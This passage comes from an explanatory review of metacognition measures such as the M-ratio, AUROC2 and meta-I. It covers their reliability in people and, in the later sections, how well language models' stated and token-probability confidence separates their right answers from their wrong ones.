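Split-half reliability is the correlation between scores from a person's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores from different days. Rahnev found a large gap between the two:

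| Trials | Split-half, average of all 17 measures | Test-retest, M-ratio | Test-retest, confidence gap between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

With 400 trials, the test-retest reliability of d′ was 0.84. The reliability of average confidence was higher, above 0.86 even with 50 trials. People's general level of confidence therefore changed little from day to day, but how efficiently their confidence tracked their errors changed a lot. The raw scores were more stable than the M-ratio, possibly because they partly measure skill, which is also stable.

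The test-retest figures come from one dataset, in which 70 people did the same task online on six days, half of them with feedback after every trial. Rahnev wants to see them replicated, but notes that a separate study of 25 people also found low reliability for the M-ratio.

The split-half figures may be too optimistic. Guggenmos analysed many more experiments and found correlations for the M-ratio of 0.6 or less with fewer than 400 trials, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. (He calls this test-retest reliability, but with real data he compared alternate trials from the same experiment.) Rahnev attributes the disagreement to experiments that mix several conditions, which he avoided. But his own figures rise surprisingly sharply, from 0.42 with 50 trials to 0.86 with 100. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard rule for how reliability grows with test length, predicts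 a rise to only about 0.60.

Task difficulty affects reliability as much as the number of trials does. In Guggenmos's simulations, 400 to 600 trials gave a reliability of about 0.8 when people got 80% of answers right, but only about 0.4 when they got 60% right, and even 1,000 trials raised the lower figure only to 0.6. How people report confidence also seems to matter. Reliability averaged 0.83 in experiments where people gave the answer and the confidence rating in one response, compared with 0.51 where the rating came afterwards.

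### Group averages and individual rankings

Low reliability affects a group average less than an individual score, because random errors in different people's scores tend to cancel out. The average of 100 people's scores varies a tenth as much as a single score. Researchers can therefore measure whether training improves self-monitoring in a group even if they cannot identify which members are best at it.

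Choosing an overseer requires individual scores. Suppose an organisation gives two candidates a 400-trial test and picks the one with the higher M-ratio. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.42 across days, the same candidate would score higher on another day about 64% of the time. With 100 trials the figure is 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. If the organisation compared the candidates' d′ instead, the same candidate would score higher on another 400-trial test about 82% of the time.

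Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions within the same people, and ideally 400 or more for comparing individuals. Guggenmos also sets the minimum at 400, with a task on which people get about 80% right. With fewer than 600 trials, he advises limiting the influence of extreme scores, for example by setting M-ratios below 0 to 0 and those above 1.6 to 1.6. Even 400 trials may not be enough for comparing individuals, since the test-retest reliability of 0.42 was obtained with that many. For group averages, Fleming's hierarchical method can work with about 50 trials per person.

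Both authors also warn against mixing easy and hard questions, which can inflate the M-ratio because people can give low confidence ratings to questions that anyone would find hard. The usual method of equalising performance adjusts difficulty after each answer, which creates this mixture.

An organisation hiring for one task may not need the M-ratio, since it has no reason to adjust for skill. A raw score such as AUROC2 is more direct, and in Rahnev's data the raw scores were also more stable across days.

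### One ability or several?

Even a reliable score would have limited use if it applied only to the tested task. An overseer who knows when she has misread a scan may not know when she has misjudged a legal argument. If metacognitive efficiency is one general ability, people with a high M-ratio on one task should tend to have a high one on others.

Early studies conflicted on whether metacognitive ability is correlated across tasks, and most had too few participants to detect a modest correlation. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) tested 181 students on four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general-knowledge questions, comparing numbers of dots, and mentally manipulating letters and digits. They used a hierarchical model to estimate the six correlations between tasks, which ranged from 0.28 to 0.69. Five were clearly above zero,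 including some between tasks on which skill was not correlated.

When Mazancieux and colleagues scored each person separately, however, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.25. Each task had just 40 trials, which makes scores less reliable, and unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.2. In their simulations, the hierarchical model came closer to the true correlations when trials were few. Still, the evidence for a general ability depends heavily on that model, and they chose it after collecting the data. They had preregistered an AUROC2 analysis but had a good reason to switch, since AUROC2 would also have picked up correlations in skill.

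A later preregistered study, *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025), supports a weaker version of the claim. It compared visual perception, memory for recent events and two kinds of general knowledge (nutrition and global economics). Tasks shared up to 15–20% of their variance in metacognition, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. The lowest correlation was between the two knowledge tasks, even though they had the same format and similar accuracy. A test's superficial similarity to a job is therefore a poor guide to whether the result will carry over.

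The format of the question can also affect whether a correlation appears. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, ran three online experiments with about 100 people each, using clusters of circles to test both vision and memory. When people chose between two clusters in both tasks, their M-ratios correlated at 0.31. When the memory task showed one cluster and asked whether it had appeared before, the correlation was 0.07, and when both tasks showed a single cluster, it was 0.09. Lee and colleagues attribute the low correlations to "no" answers in the memory task, because people find it hard to judge how sure they are that something was absent. An overseer who checks one AI answer at a time for errors faces a similar difficulty. But with only 120 trials per task, noise may explain part of the difference between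 the experiments.

Other evidence points to separate abilities. Meunier-Duperray, Mazancieux and colleagues (2025), in *Does age affect metacognition?*, tested 443 people aged 18 to 79. Metacognitive efficiency declined with age for memory of recent events, rose for general knowledge, and did not change for perception or executive function. A single ability could not follow all three patterns, although the older participants' scores did correlate across tasks. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) reports higher efficiency for memory than for perception among 24 people and interprets this as evidence of domain-specific limits. This is weaker evidence because the same people could be best at monitoring both, even if everyone found memory easier to monitor.

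The broadest study, *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, combines ten tasks from three samples of 253 to 547 adults in Denmark and Poland. It found weak generality across tasks, with one component for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks. This fits most of the other results. If scores on two tasks correlate at 0.4, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on one can be expected to score 0.4 standard deviations above average on the other. A correlation of that size is useful for studying groups, but too weak to certify an overseer for work the test did not cover.

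Metacognitive bias is also consistent across tasks to some extent. In the study by Mazancieux and colleagues, correlations between people's average confidence on different tasks ranged from 0.19 to 0.39. Average confidence is also very stable from day to day, so an organisation can measure an overseer's general over- or underconfidence with far fewer trials than it needs to measure metacognitive efficiency.

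### The M-ratio and its rivals

Despite these faults, Rahnev recommends the M-ratio as the default. Critics had usually shown its weaknesses without running the same tests on the alternatives. When he tested them all, no measure clearly beat it. Raw scores depend too much on skill, difference measures overcorrect for it, and meta-uncertainty is imprecise. Meta-noise and two of the other ratios did about as well as the M-ratio, but researchers have a decade of M-ratio results to compare with new ones. He suggests checking important findings with a second measure, such as meta-noise, which metacognitive bias shifts in the opposite direction from the M-ratio.

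Katyal and Fleming defend the approach on the broader grounds that confidence in one's own answer is a judgement about a judgement, so how well it tracks accuracy is a natural measure of metacognition. They accept that confidence in single answers is only one part of metacognition.

Advocates of process models want to find the cause of poor self-monitoring, which the M-ratio cannot identify. A process model also makes its assumptions explicit and can produce one score from an experiment with several levels of difficulty, which would inflate the M-ratio. Rahnev expects such models to replace the M-ratio eventually, but it is hard to choose one. In his data, the correlation between meta-noise and meta-uncertainty was only 0.03 to 0.15, so they can hardly be measuring the same ability. Shekhar and Rahnev (2023) compared process models of perceptual confidence in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*,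 and the best-fitting model differed between experiments.

Some researchers also question whether confidence is an estimate of accuracy. According to *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (2025), it often behaves more like an estimate of how likely a person would be to make the same choice again. By that definition, a person with a consistent bias can be confident and wrong without any failure of self-monitoring. The definition may be better for a theory of metacognition, but an overseer's confidence still has to separate right answers from wrong ones.

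Dayan prefers meta-I because it needs no model of the evidence and rewards finer distinctions, such as between an 82% and an 88% chance of being right. But Rahnev did not include meta-I among the 17 measures he compared, so his results don't show whether it would rank people more consistently from one day to the next.

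## Can the measures be applied to language models?

Many tests of language models use open-ended questions, which suit AUROC2 and meta-I but not the M-ratio. Even AUROC2 and meta-I require every answer to have a confidence level and to be graded accurately as right or wrong. Researchers have sometimes used the measures where these conditions did not hold, and some have had to withdraw prominent findings.

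### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 33 models multiple-choice questions and asked them for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 (pure guess) to 100 (certain). This verbalised confidence can be collected from any model because it requires only the text of the reply.

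Researchers can also use token probabilities. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but longer answers get lower values simply for being longer. Researchers usually correct for this by taking the geometric mean. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. Some companies do not disclose their models' token probabilities, so researchers cannot use this method on those models.

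Another option is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten replies name Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and someone has to decide when two differently worded replies count as the same answer.

Finally, a researcher can offer the model a choice instead of asking for a rating. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) had models choose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. The main score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate for right ones. A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 30 points, which corresponds to an AUROC2 of 0.65. A model that keeps every answer or withdraws every answer scores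 zero.

These sources can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability reflects how likely the model was to produce particular words. If a model is equally likely to write "Holland" and "the Netherlands", each name may have a probability of only 0.5, even though the model would name the same country every time. A stated number is itself generated text and depends on how the prompt asks for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests that this number reflects a separate internal evaluation, not merely the token probabilities.

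*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed 30 models on 10 tasks and found only weak agreement between stated and internal confidence on individual answers. Stated confidence may not mainly reflect correctness. In four models studied in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), it was a better predictor of whether the model would later decline to answer than of whether the answer was right. Token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence in small models could be uninformative, while the spread of the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

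According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. An overseer usually sees only the model's text, so a good calibration result for token probabilities may not apply to the confidence stated there.

Sensitivity measured from a model's choices can also differ from sensitivity measured from its confidence ratings. Twenty models took both of Cacioli's tests, and their AUROC2 values from keep-or-withdraw and betting choices did not correlate with their values from stated confidence numbers. The two tests used different questions, which may partly explain the result.

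Even a single source of confidence can give different results for the same answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities. The token probabilities had an average AUROC2 of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. Stated confidence had an AUROC2 of 0.70 throughout, so it did better than the token probabilities in the first case and worse in the second. In eight of the 20 combinations, the ranking of the two sources reversed by more than sampling error could explain.

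Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove the average advantage of stated confidence. The original prompt is the natural one to use for reading token probabilities, because under any other prompt they describe an answer that the model did not give to that prompt.

### The M-ratio on open questions

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperature settings, which control how randomly it picks tokens, giving 224,000 answers. The paper measured confidence as the average logarithm of the token probabilities. It originally used the M-ratio to compare how efficiently the models monitored themselves.

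The M-ratio requires two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers, and a question such as "Who painted *Guernica*?" has neither. The usual workaround is to treat correctness as the stimulus, so the table of counts has one row for wrong answers and one for right answers. The analyst then divides the confidence scale into, say, eight bins and treats the lower four as one response and the upper four as the other, with the lowest and highest bins counted as the most confident responses.

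With this arrangement, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same confidence figures. Suppose the figures for right answers and for wrong answers follow two equally wide bell curves whose peaks are one standard deviation apart. Splitting the scale midway between the peaks gives a d′ of 1. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 has evidence that follows the same two curves, so its answers would be spread over the bins in the same way on each side of the split. Meta-d′ is therefore also 1, and so is the M-ratio.

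If the peaks are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. Both d′ and meta-d′ are then 0.2, and the M-ratio is still 1. Apart from sampling error, the ratio differs from 1 only if the curves are not the equally wide bell curves that the model assumes. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios ranked in almost the same order as the curves' relative widths, with a correlation of 0.95.

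Sampling error in the M-ratio can be large when d′ is small. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, calculated this M-ratio for one model in two numerical formats, one of them compressed to save memory, using the same 3,000 questions for both. Arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio of four subjects in the compressed version (0.61) and the highest in the other (1.54), while the order of the subjects by AUROC2 did not change. Cacioli attributes the change in M-ratio order to shifts in d′, which was below 0.9 for every subject. Each subject had fewer than 1,000 questions, so small errors in estimating meta-d′ or d′ could also have changed the ratio a lot.

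In the second version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with normalised meta-I, which can be calculated without d′. Cacioli presents normalised meta-I as a measure of efficiency, but it still depends on skill. In these data, it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC2.

### When the scorer is wrong

Changing the measure did not correct errors in marking the answers. The automatic scorer accepted an answer if it matched a listed answer exactly or was spelled very similarly. Such a scorer accepts "Pablo Picasso" but may reject "The painter was Pablo Picasso, who finished it in 1937". Cacioli compared the scorer's marks with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The rates differed because some models gave longer answers than others.

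Scoring errors can make confidence look more informative than it is. If longer answers tend to have lower average token probabilities, and the scorer tends to wrongly reject longer answers, confidence will predict the scorer's mistakes as well as the model's.

The third version of the paper also accepts any answer that contains a listed one, which raised agreement with the human judges from 0.76 to 0.86. Measured accuracy rose for every model, by between 2.7 and 13.3 percentage points. These are the corrected results at a temperature of 1:

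| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Normalised meta-I, TriviaQA | Normalised meta-I, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The second version had reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. Mistral appeared to be the least accurate model and the best at monitoring itself. After the correction, its meta-I on TriviaQA fell from first place to third, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. The rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction would arise by chance a third of the time.

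Several findings still held. In all four models, confidence was less informative for science and technology than for any of the other five subjects. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but barely changed meta-I in three of the four models. The relative widths of the confidence curves differed between models, and the models ranked in the same order on both sets of questions. Models with a higher meta-I gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions on which they were most confident. This last result is partly due to the method, because both figures are calculated from the same confidence values and marks.

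The corrected figures are still provisional. In a further check of seven models, 18% of the answers the new scorer rejected were right, and this share was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. The paper's text still describes Gemma-2's confidence as the least informative on both sets of questions, but in the corrected table Mistral's is the least informative on Natural Questions.

Other automatic scorers have similar faults. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, re-examined 168 free-text answers that a string-matching grader had marked wrong in the keep-or-withdraw test, and found that 83 were right. The grader rejected "(1+√5)/2" because the listed answer was "golden ratio". It also accepted 2.7141 for the constant *e*, which is about 2.7183.

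A grader can have a good overall score and still have this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tested an automatic labeller that flagged unsupported assertions in replies to six versions of a prompt. Measured against a separate language model's labels, its overall F1 score was 0.92 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But its false-alarm rate was 3% for one version of the prompt and 33% for another, which could make the prompts appear to differ when they don't.

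### The case for two-way tasks

Servajean and Servajean argue that researchers should use meta-d′ whenever a task can be set up as a choice between two answers, because AUROC2 also depends on skill at the task. They had three models do the missing-word task, judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and judge whether a sentence came from speech or writing. AUROC2 tended to rise with d′ (rank correlation 0.9). In one comparison between two models on different tasks, one model had the higher AUROC2 and the other had the higher M-ratio.

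Researchers can extend meta-d′ to open questions by relabelling answers as correct or incorrect, but this may break the method's assumptions. Cacioli objects more strongly that the relabelled d′ does not measure skill at all, so dividing meta-d′ by it, as the M-ratio does, cannot correct for skill. The two positions are compatible. The M-ratio suits real two-way decisions, while open questions call for AUROC2 or meta-I, reported together with accuracy.

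Researchers can also redesign the task. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes a method that converts multiple-choice questions into questions with two options before calculating a measure closely related to the M-ratio. But this changes the skill being tested. Choosing between Picasso and Braque is easier than recalling who painted *Guernica*, and a model may monitor itself well on one task and badly on the other.

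Servajean and Servajean showed their models one sentence at a time, but they point out that the assumption of equally wide curves would be safer if the models were asked to choose between two stimuli.

### How the confidence scale changes the result

Models use few of the values on a scale from 0 to 100, and the many tied ratings limit sensitivity. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for whole-number ratings on general-knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. For every model, the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of the ratings. The most frequent value was always 90, 95 or 100, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right.

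Dai and Wang then changed the scale while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The averages over the six models were:

| Scale | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
| 0–20 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| 0–100 | 1.53 | 0.77 |
| 20–100 | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| 60–100 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

The 0–20 scale gave the highest meta-d′ for every model. On the 60–100 scale, the models' ratings clustered near the top. Ratings also tended to be round numbers on irregular scales, such as 0–73, where at least 71% of each model's ratings were multiples of five. Dai and Wang suggest that this is because round numbers are common in training text.

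The paper's calculations make these scores hard to interpret. It derives d′ from confidence and correctness, the workaround that Cacioli rejected. It calculates meta-d′ by applying the z-score formula to high and low confidence, which Fleming and Lau advise against. It also rescales every rating to 0–1 and counts those above a fixed threshold, either 0.9 or 0.95, as high confidence. With a threshold of 0.9, a rating of 95 counts as high on the 0–100 scale but low on the 60–100 scale, where it becomes 0.875. Some of the difference between scales could therefore come from the threshold.

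ECE uses no such threshold, and it too was best on the 0–20 scale for all six models. That supports the shorter scale for calibration, but not necessarily for sensitivity. Comparing AUROC2 across the scales would test sensitivity more cleanly, since AUROC2 doesn't depend on a single threshold. Until then, scores from studies that used different scales may not be comparable.

### Ratings that the model never gave

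A program called a parser usually extracts the answer and the rating from each reply. In the first version of Cacioli's atlas, the parser entered 50 whenever it found no rating. It did so for 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the paper reported an AUROC2 of 0.53, barely above chance. About 90% of the answers with a filled-in 50 were right, so hundreds of right answers ranked below every wrong answer rated above 50.

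Without the false ratings, AUROC2 is 0.80. This figure is still uncertain because it comes from only 518 answers and the model left out its rating more often in some subjects than in others.

A similar fault affected DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in the keep-or-withdraw test. The model declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions. The testing software recorded each refusal as an answer the model had kept and bet on, and the grader then marked it wrong. As a result, DeepSeek-R1 seemed most confident when it was mistaken, a finding Cacioli later withdrew.

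Parsing errors can outnumber genuine labelling errors. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models assess their own abilities, one author checked 420 automatic labels by hand and disagreed with 42. Parsing errors caused 40 of these disagreements.

### Accurate models make too few errors

Type 2 measures compare right answers with wrong ones, so a model that is rarely wrong provides little to compare. Each wrong answer counts equally in AUROC2, so a change in the confidence of one can move AUROC2 by up to 0.1 if there are ten errors, and by up to a third if there are three. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about 12 errors on 250 questions, and needs about 2,000 questions to make 100.

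In the atlas, Cacioli divided each model's results into six subject areas of up to 250 questions. Half of these groups had 20 errors or fewer, and one had only two. More than a third of the 95% intervals for AUROC2 were wider than 0.25, roughly the difference between a poor result and a good one. When Cacioli split the questions randomly into two halves, the models' overall AUROC2 values correlated at 0.87, but a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across subjects correlated at only about 0.16. Showing that a model monitors itself better in law than in physics would therefore need far more data.

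The same shortage of errors makes it hard to show that a model is confident about everything. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli proposes checking for this before calculating any other measure. To show with reasonable certainty that a model keeps more than 90% of its wrong answers, a tester needs at least 35 errors if the model keeps all of them, and at least 139 if it keeps 95%. Ten of the 20 models in the keep-or-withdraw test made fewer than 35 errors on 452 questions.

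Servajean and Servajean avoided the problem by using 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task. Harder questions produce errors faster, but the questions should all be about equally difficult, as they are in tests of people.

### A checklist for these studies

- **Source:** Find out whether the confidence is a stated number, a token probability, agreement between samples or a choice. For token probabilities, check what text came before the answer.
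- **Task:** Accept an M-ratio only if the model made a two-way decision and its confidence was recorded separately. For other tasks, look for AUROC2 or meta-I alongside accuracy.
- **Marks:** Have people check a sample of each model's answers, and compare the scorer's error rates between models as well as its overall accuracy.
- **Scale:** Look at how often each rating occurs, and be cautious about comparing results from different scales.
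- **Missing data:** Count refusals and unreadable ratings for each model. Exclude them from the analysis instead of filling in a number.
- **Errors:** Plan the study around the expected number of wrong answers, and give an interval with every score.
- **Versions:** Check for a newer version of the paper. Corrections to the marks or the parsing have reversed some conclusions.

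## How well does models' confidence separate their right answers from their wrong ones?

In most tests, language models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but the confidence levels overlap a lot. In the largest comparison so far, the best model had an AUROC2 of 0.81, so a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one about four times out of five. The worst model scored at chance. A model can score well by recognising questions that are hard for everyone, so a good score does not necessarily show that it can detect its own mistakes.

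### Three models on two-way tasks

Servajean and Servajean used two-way tasks, which allow a proper comparison with an ideal observer. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 had to look for missing words, tell positive sentences from negative ones, and tell speech from writing.

The nine M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. All were clearly below 1, so the models' confidence never reflected all the evidence behind their answers. People typically have an M-ratio of about 0.8 in perceptual experiments, which is within that range, although the tasks are very different.

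Greater skill did not come with clearly better self-monitoring. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, but its M-ratio was only slightly higher, and the difference was too uncertain to count as meaningful. The M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek varied little across tasks, while Mistral's differed by up to 0.20.

In the one comparison where AUROC2 and the M-ratio ranked the models differently, DeepSeek had the higher AUROC2 when judging whether sentences were positive or negative, and Mistral had the higher M-ratio when telling speech from writing. Mistral's task was harder for it, which lowered its AUROC2, but its confidence ratings reflected more of the evidence it had. An overseer would still have got better warning of errors from DeepSeek's ratings.

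### Thirty-three models on exam questions

Cacioli's atlas covers many more models. Cacioli measured their stated confidence on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. In the corrected second version, AUROC2 ranges from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model from Google, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

High accuracy does not guarantee high sensitivity. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 95.1% of the questions correctly, but Gemini's AUROC2 was only 0.731. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.649, while the company's small open model GPT-oss-20B scored 0.793. Cacioli collected the data in March and April 2026, so the atlas does not include the stronger models released since.

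These are the averages over all 33 models for the atlas's six subject groups:

| Subject group | Mean AUROC2 | Models for which it ranked first | Models for which it ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

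The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied subjects, such as law, medicine and accounting. These subjects ranked first in all 500 random resamplings of the questions, even though the models were least accurate on them, at 83%. Cacioli suggests that an applied question often depends on a specific fact that the model either has or lacks, while a formal problem can go wrong at a plausible intermediate step. The atlas does not test this explanation.

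Applied subjects were not reliably ahead of factual recall in the ranking. Subjects within a group were no more alike than subjects from different groups, so the result for applied subjects as a whole may not hold for law or accounting alone. The profiles of single models are based on too few errors to be reliable, so a company choosing a model for legal work would have to test it on legal questions.

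Models' scores for stated confidence do not predict their scores in the keep-or-withdraw test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC2 of 0.765, but the model kept 96% of its wrong answers when it could withdraw them. In contrast, three Gemma 3 models' choices to keep or withdraw answers carried some information about correctness, but their stated confidence had an AUROC2 of only 0.498 to 0.565. A good score for stated confidence therefore does not guarantee that a model will withdraw doubtful answers when a system needs it to.

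### Better monitoring or fewer errors?

AUROC2 can rise from one version of a model to the next even if the model's confidence on every question stays the same. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to 100 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and 60% to another 10 wrong ones. Its AUROC2 is 0.75. The next version has the same confidence on every question but corrects nine of the ten wrong answers given 95%. AUROC2 rises to 0.95 because only one wrong answer now has the same confidence as the right ones.

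To separate this effect from better monitoring, Cacioli took the questions that an earlier model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. He then checked how many the later model answered correctly, and whether its confidence had fallen on the ones it still got wrong.

| Models | AUROC2 | Confident errors by the earlier model | Share corrected | Change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
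| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |

Gemma 4 improved on Gemma 3 mainly by correcting errors, but it also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had got right, with an average confidence of 91%. Opus 4.5 corrected far fewer of its predecessor's confident errors but was eight points less confident in those that remained, which Cacioli interprets as better monitoring. Confidence might fall somewhat by chance, because the method selects questions on which the earlier model was unusually confident. But the same selection produced no fall between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so chance probably does not explain the eight-point drop.

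The difference matters on harder questions, where a model that has only removed errors will make new ones. Its improved score is not evidence that it will be less confident in those errors.

Even Opus's improvement may not mean that it detects its own errors. On the 80 questions, Opus 4.5's confidence fell by about eight points whether or not it had corrected the answer. Its confidence averaged 81% on the questions it still got wrong and 78% on those it now got right. It had become better at marking these questions as risky, but its confidence did not separate the wrong answers among them from the right ones.

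### Recognising hard questions

If a model's confidence reflects only how hard a question is in general, it is still useful to an overseer, but another model could provide the same warning. An experienced examiner can often do the same for a student they don't know, by predicting which questions the student will get wrong. Such confidence will also miss errors peculiar to the model, such as a slip on an easy question.

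One way to test for self-monitoring is to control for difficulty. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 artificial case descriptions with evidence of varying strength for either Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. Some cases contained conflicting evidence, and others lacked important information. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, received each case in three prompt formats, chose a diagnosis and rated its confidence.

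On the 108 trials that had a right answer, the model was 93.5% accurate and had an AUROC2 of 0.876. Its confidence was still about five points higher on right answers than on wrong ones after adjustment for the strength and quality of the evidence and for the prompt format, so it seems to reflect more than the difficulty of the trial.

But the model made only seven errors, all on cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's. The evidence conflicted in five, and information was missing in two. The errors therefore came from at most six case descriptions, and the adjustment cannot show whether the model detected its errors or those particular cases were hard for it. An exploratory M-ratio was only 0.31, but seven errors are too few to make that estimate reliable either. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same cases, so its AUROC2 is undefined.

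Another approach is to compare a model's predictions about its own answers with another model's predictions about them. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own answers and each other's were right. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. Qwen, the stronger model, was better than Llama even at predicting Llama's correctness.

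*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts another's. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared probes on the model's own activations with probes on another model's.

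On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations predicted its success little or no better than another model's activations did. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's did, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and question set. On the mathematical questions, they still gave no advantage.

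This test probably exaggerates the advantage. If the other model's activations contain a signal about that model's own success, the signal is misleading about the first model's success on every question that only one of the two models gets right. But such a signal would itself be a form of self-knowledge, so the result is still decent evidence that these models have some private information about which facts they can recall, though much of what predicts their success is available to an outsider.

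Models may have better self-knowledge in other areas, such as explaining their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But predicting an answer is different from knowing whether it is right. A model could correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia without having any indication that this answer is wrong.

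Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chance of success before they tried a problem, and then to rate how likely their answer was to be right. On 100 problems, Gemini 3 Flash's first rating had an AUROC2 of 0.82 and its second 0.74. The model gave the first rating before it had an answer, so most of the useful information must have come from the question. Gemma 4's second rating was better than its first, at 0.66 compared with 0.53.

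Cao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the same problems several times. Its confidence varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, partly because repeated attempts usually succeed or fail together. Still, picking the attempt with the highest confidence did no better than taking a single attempt.

### Where the stated number comes from

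*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traced stated confidence through the layers of Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a request for a confidence rating. They concentrated on the line break right after the answer, where the model has processed the question and answer but not the request, because it processes text in order.

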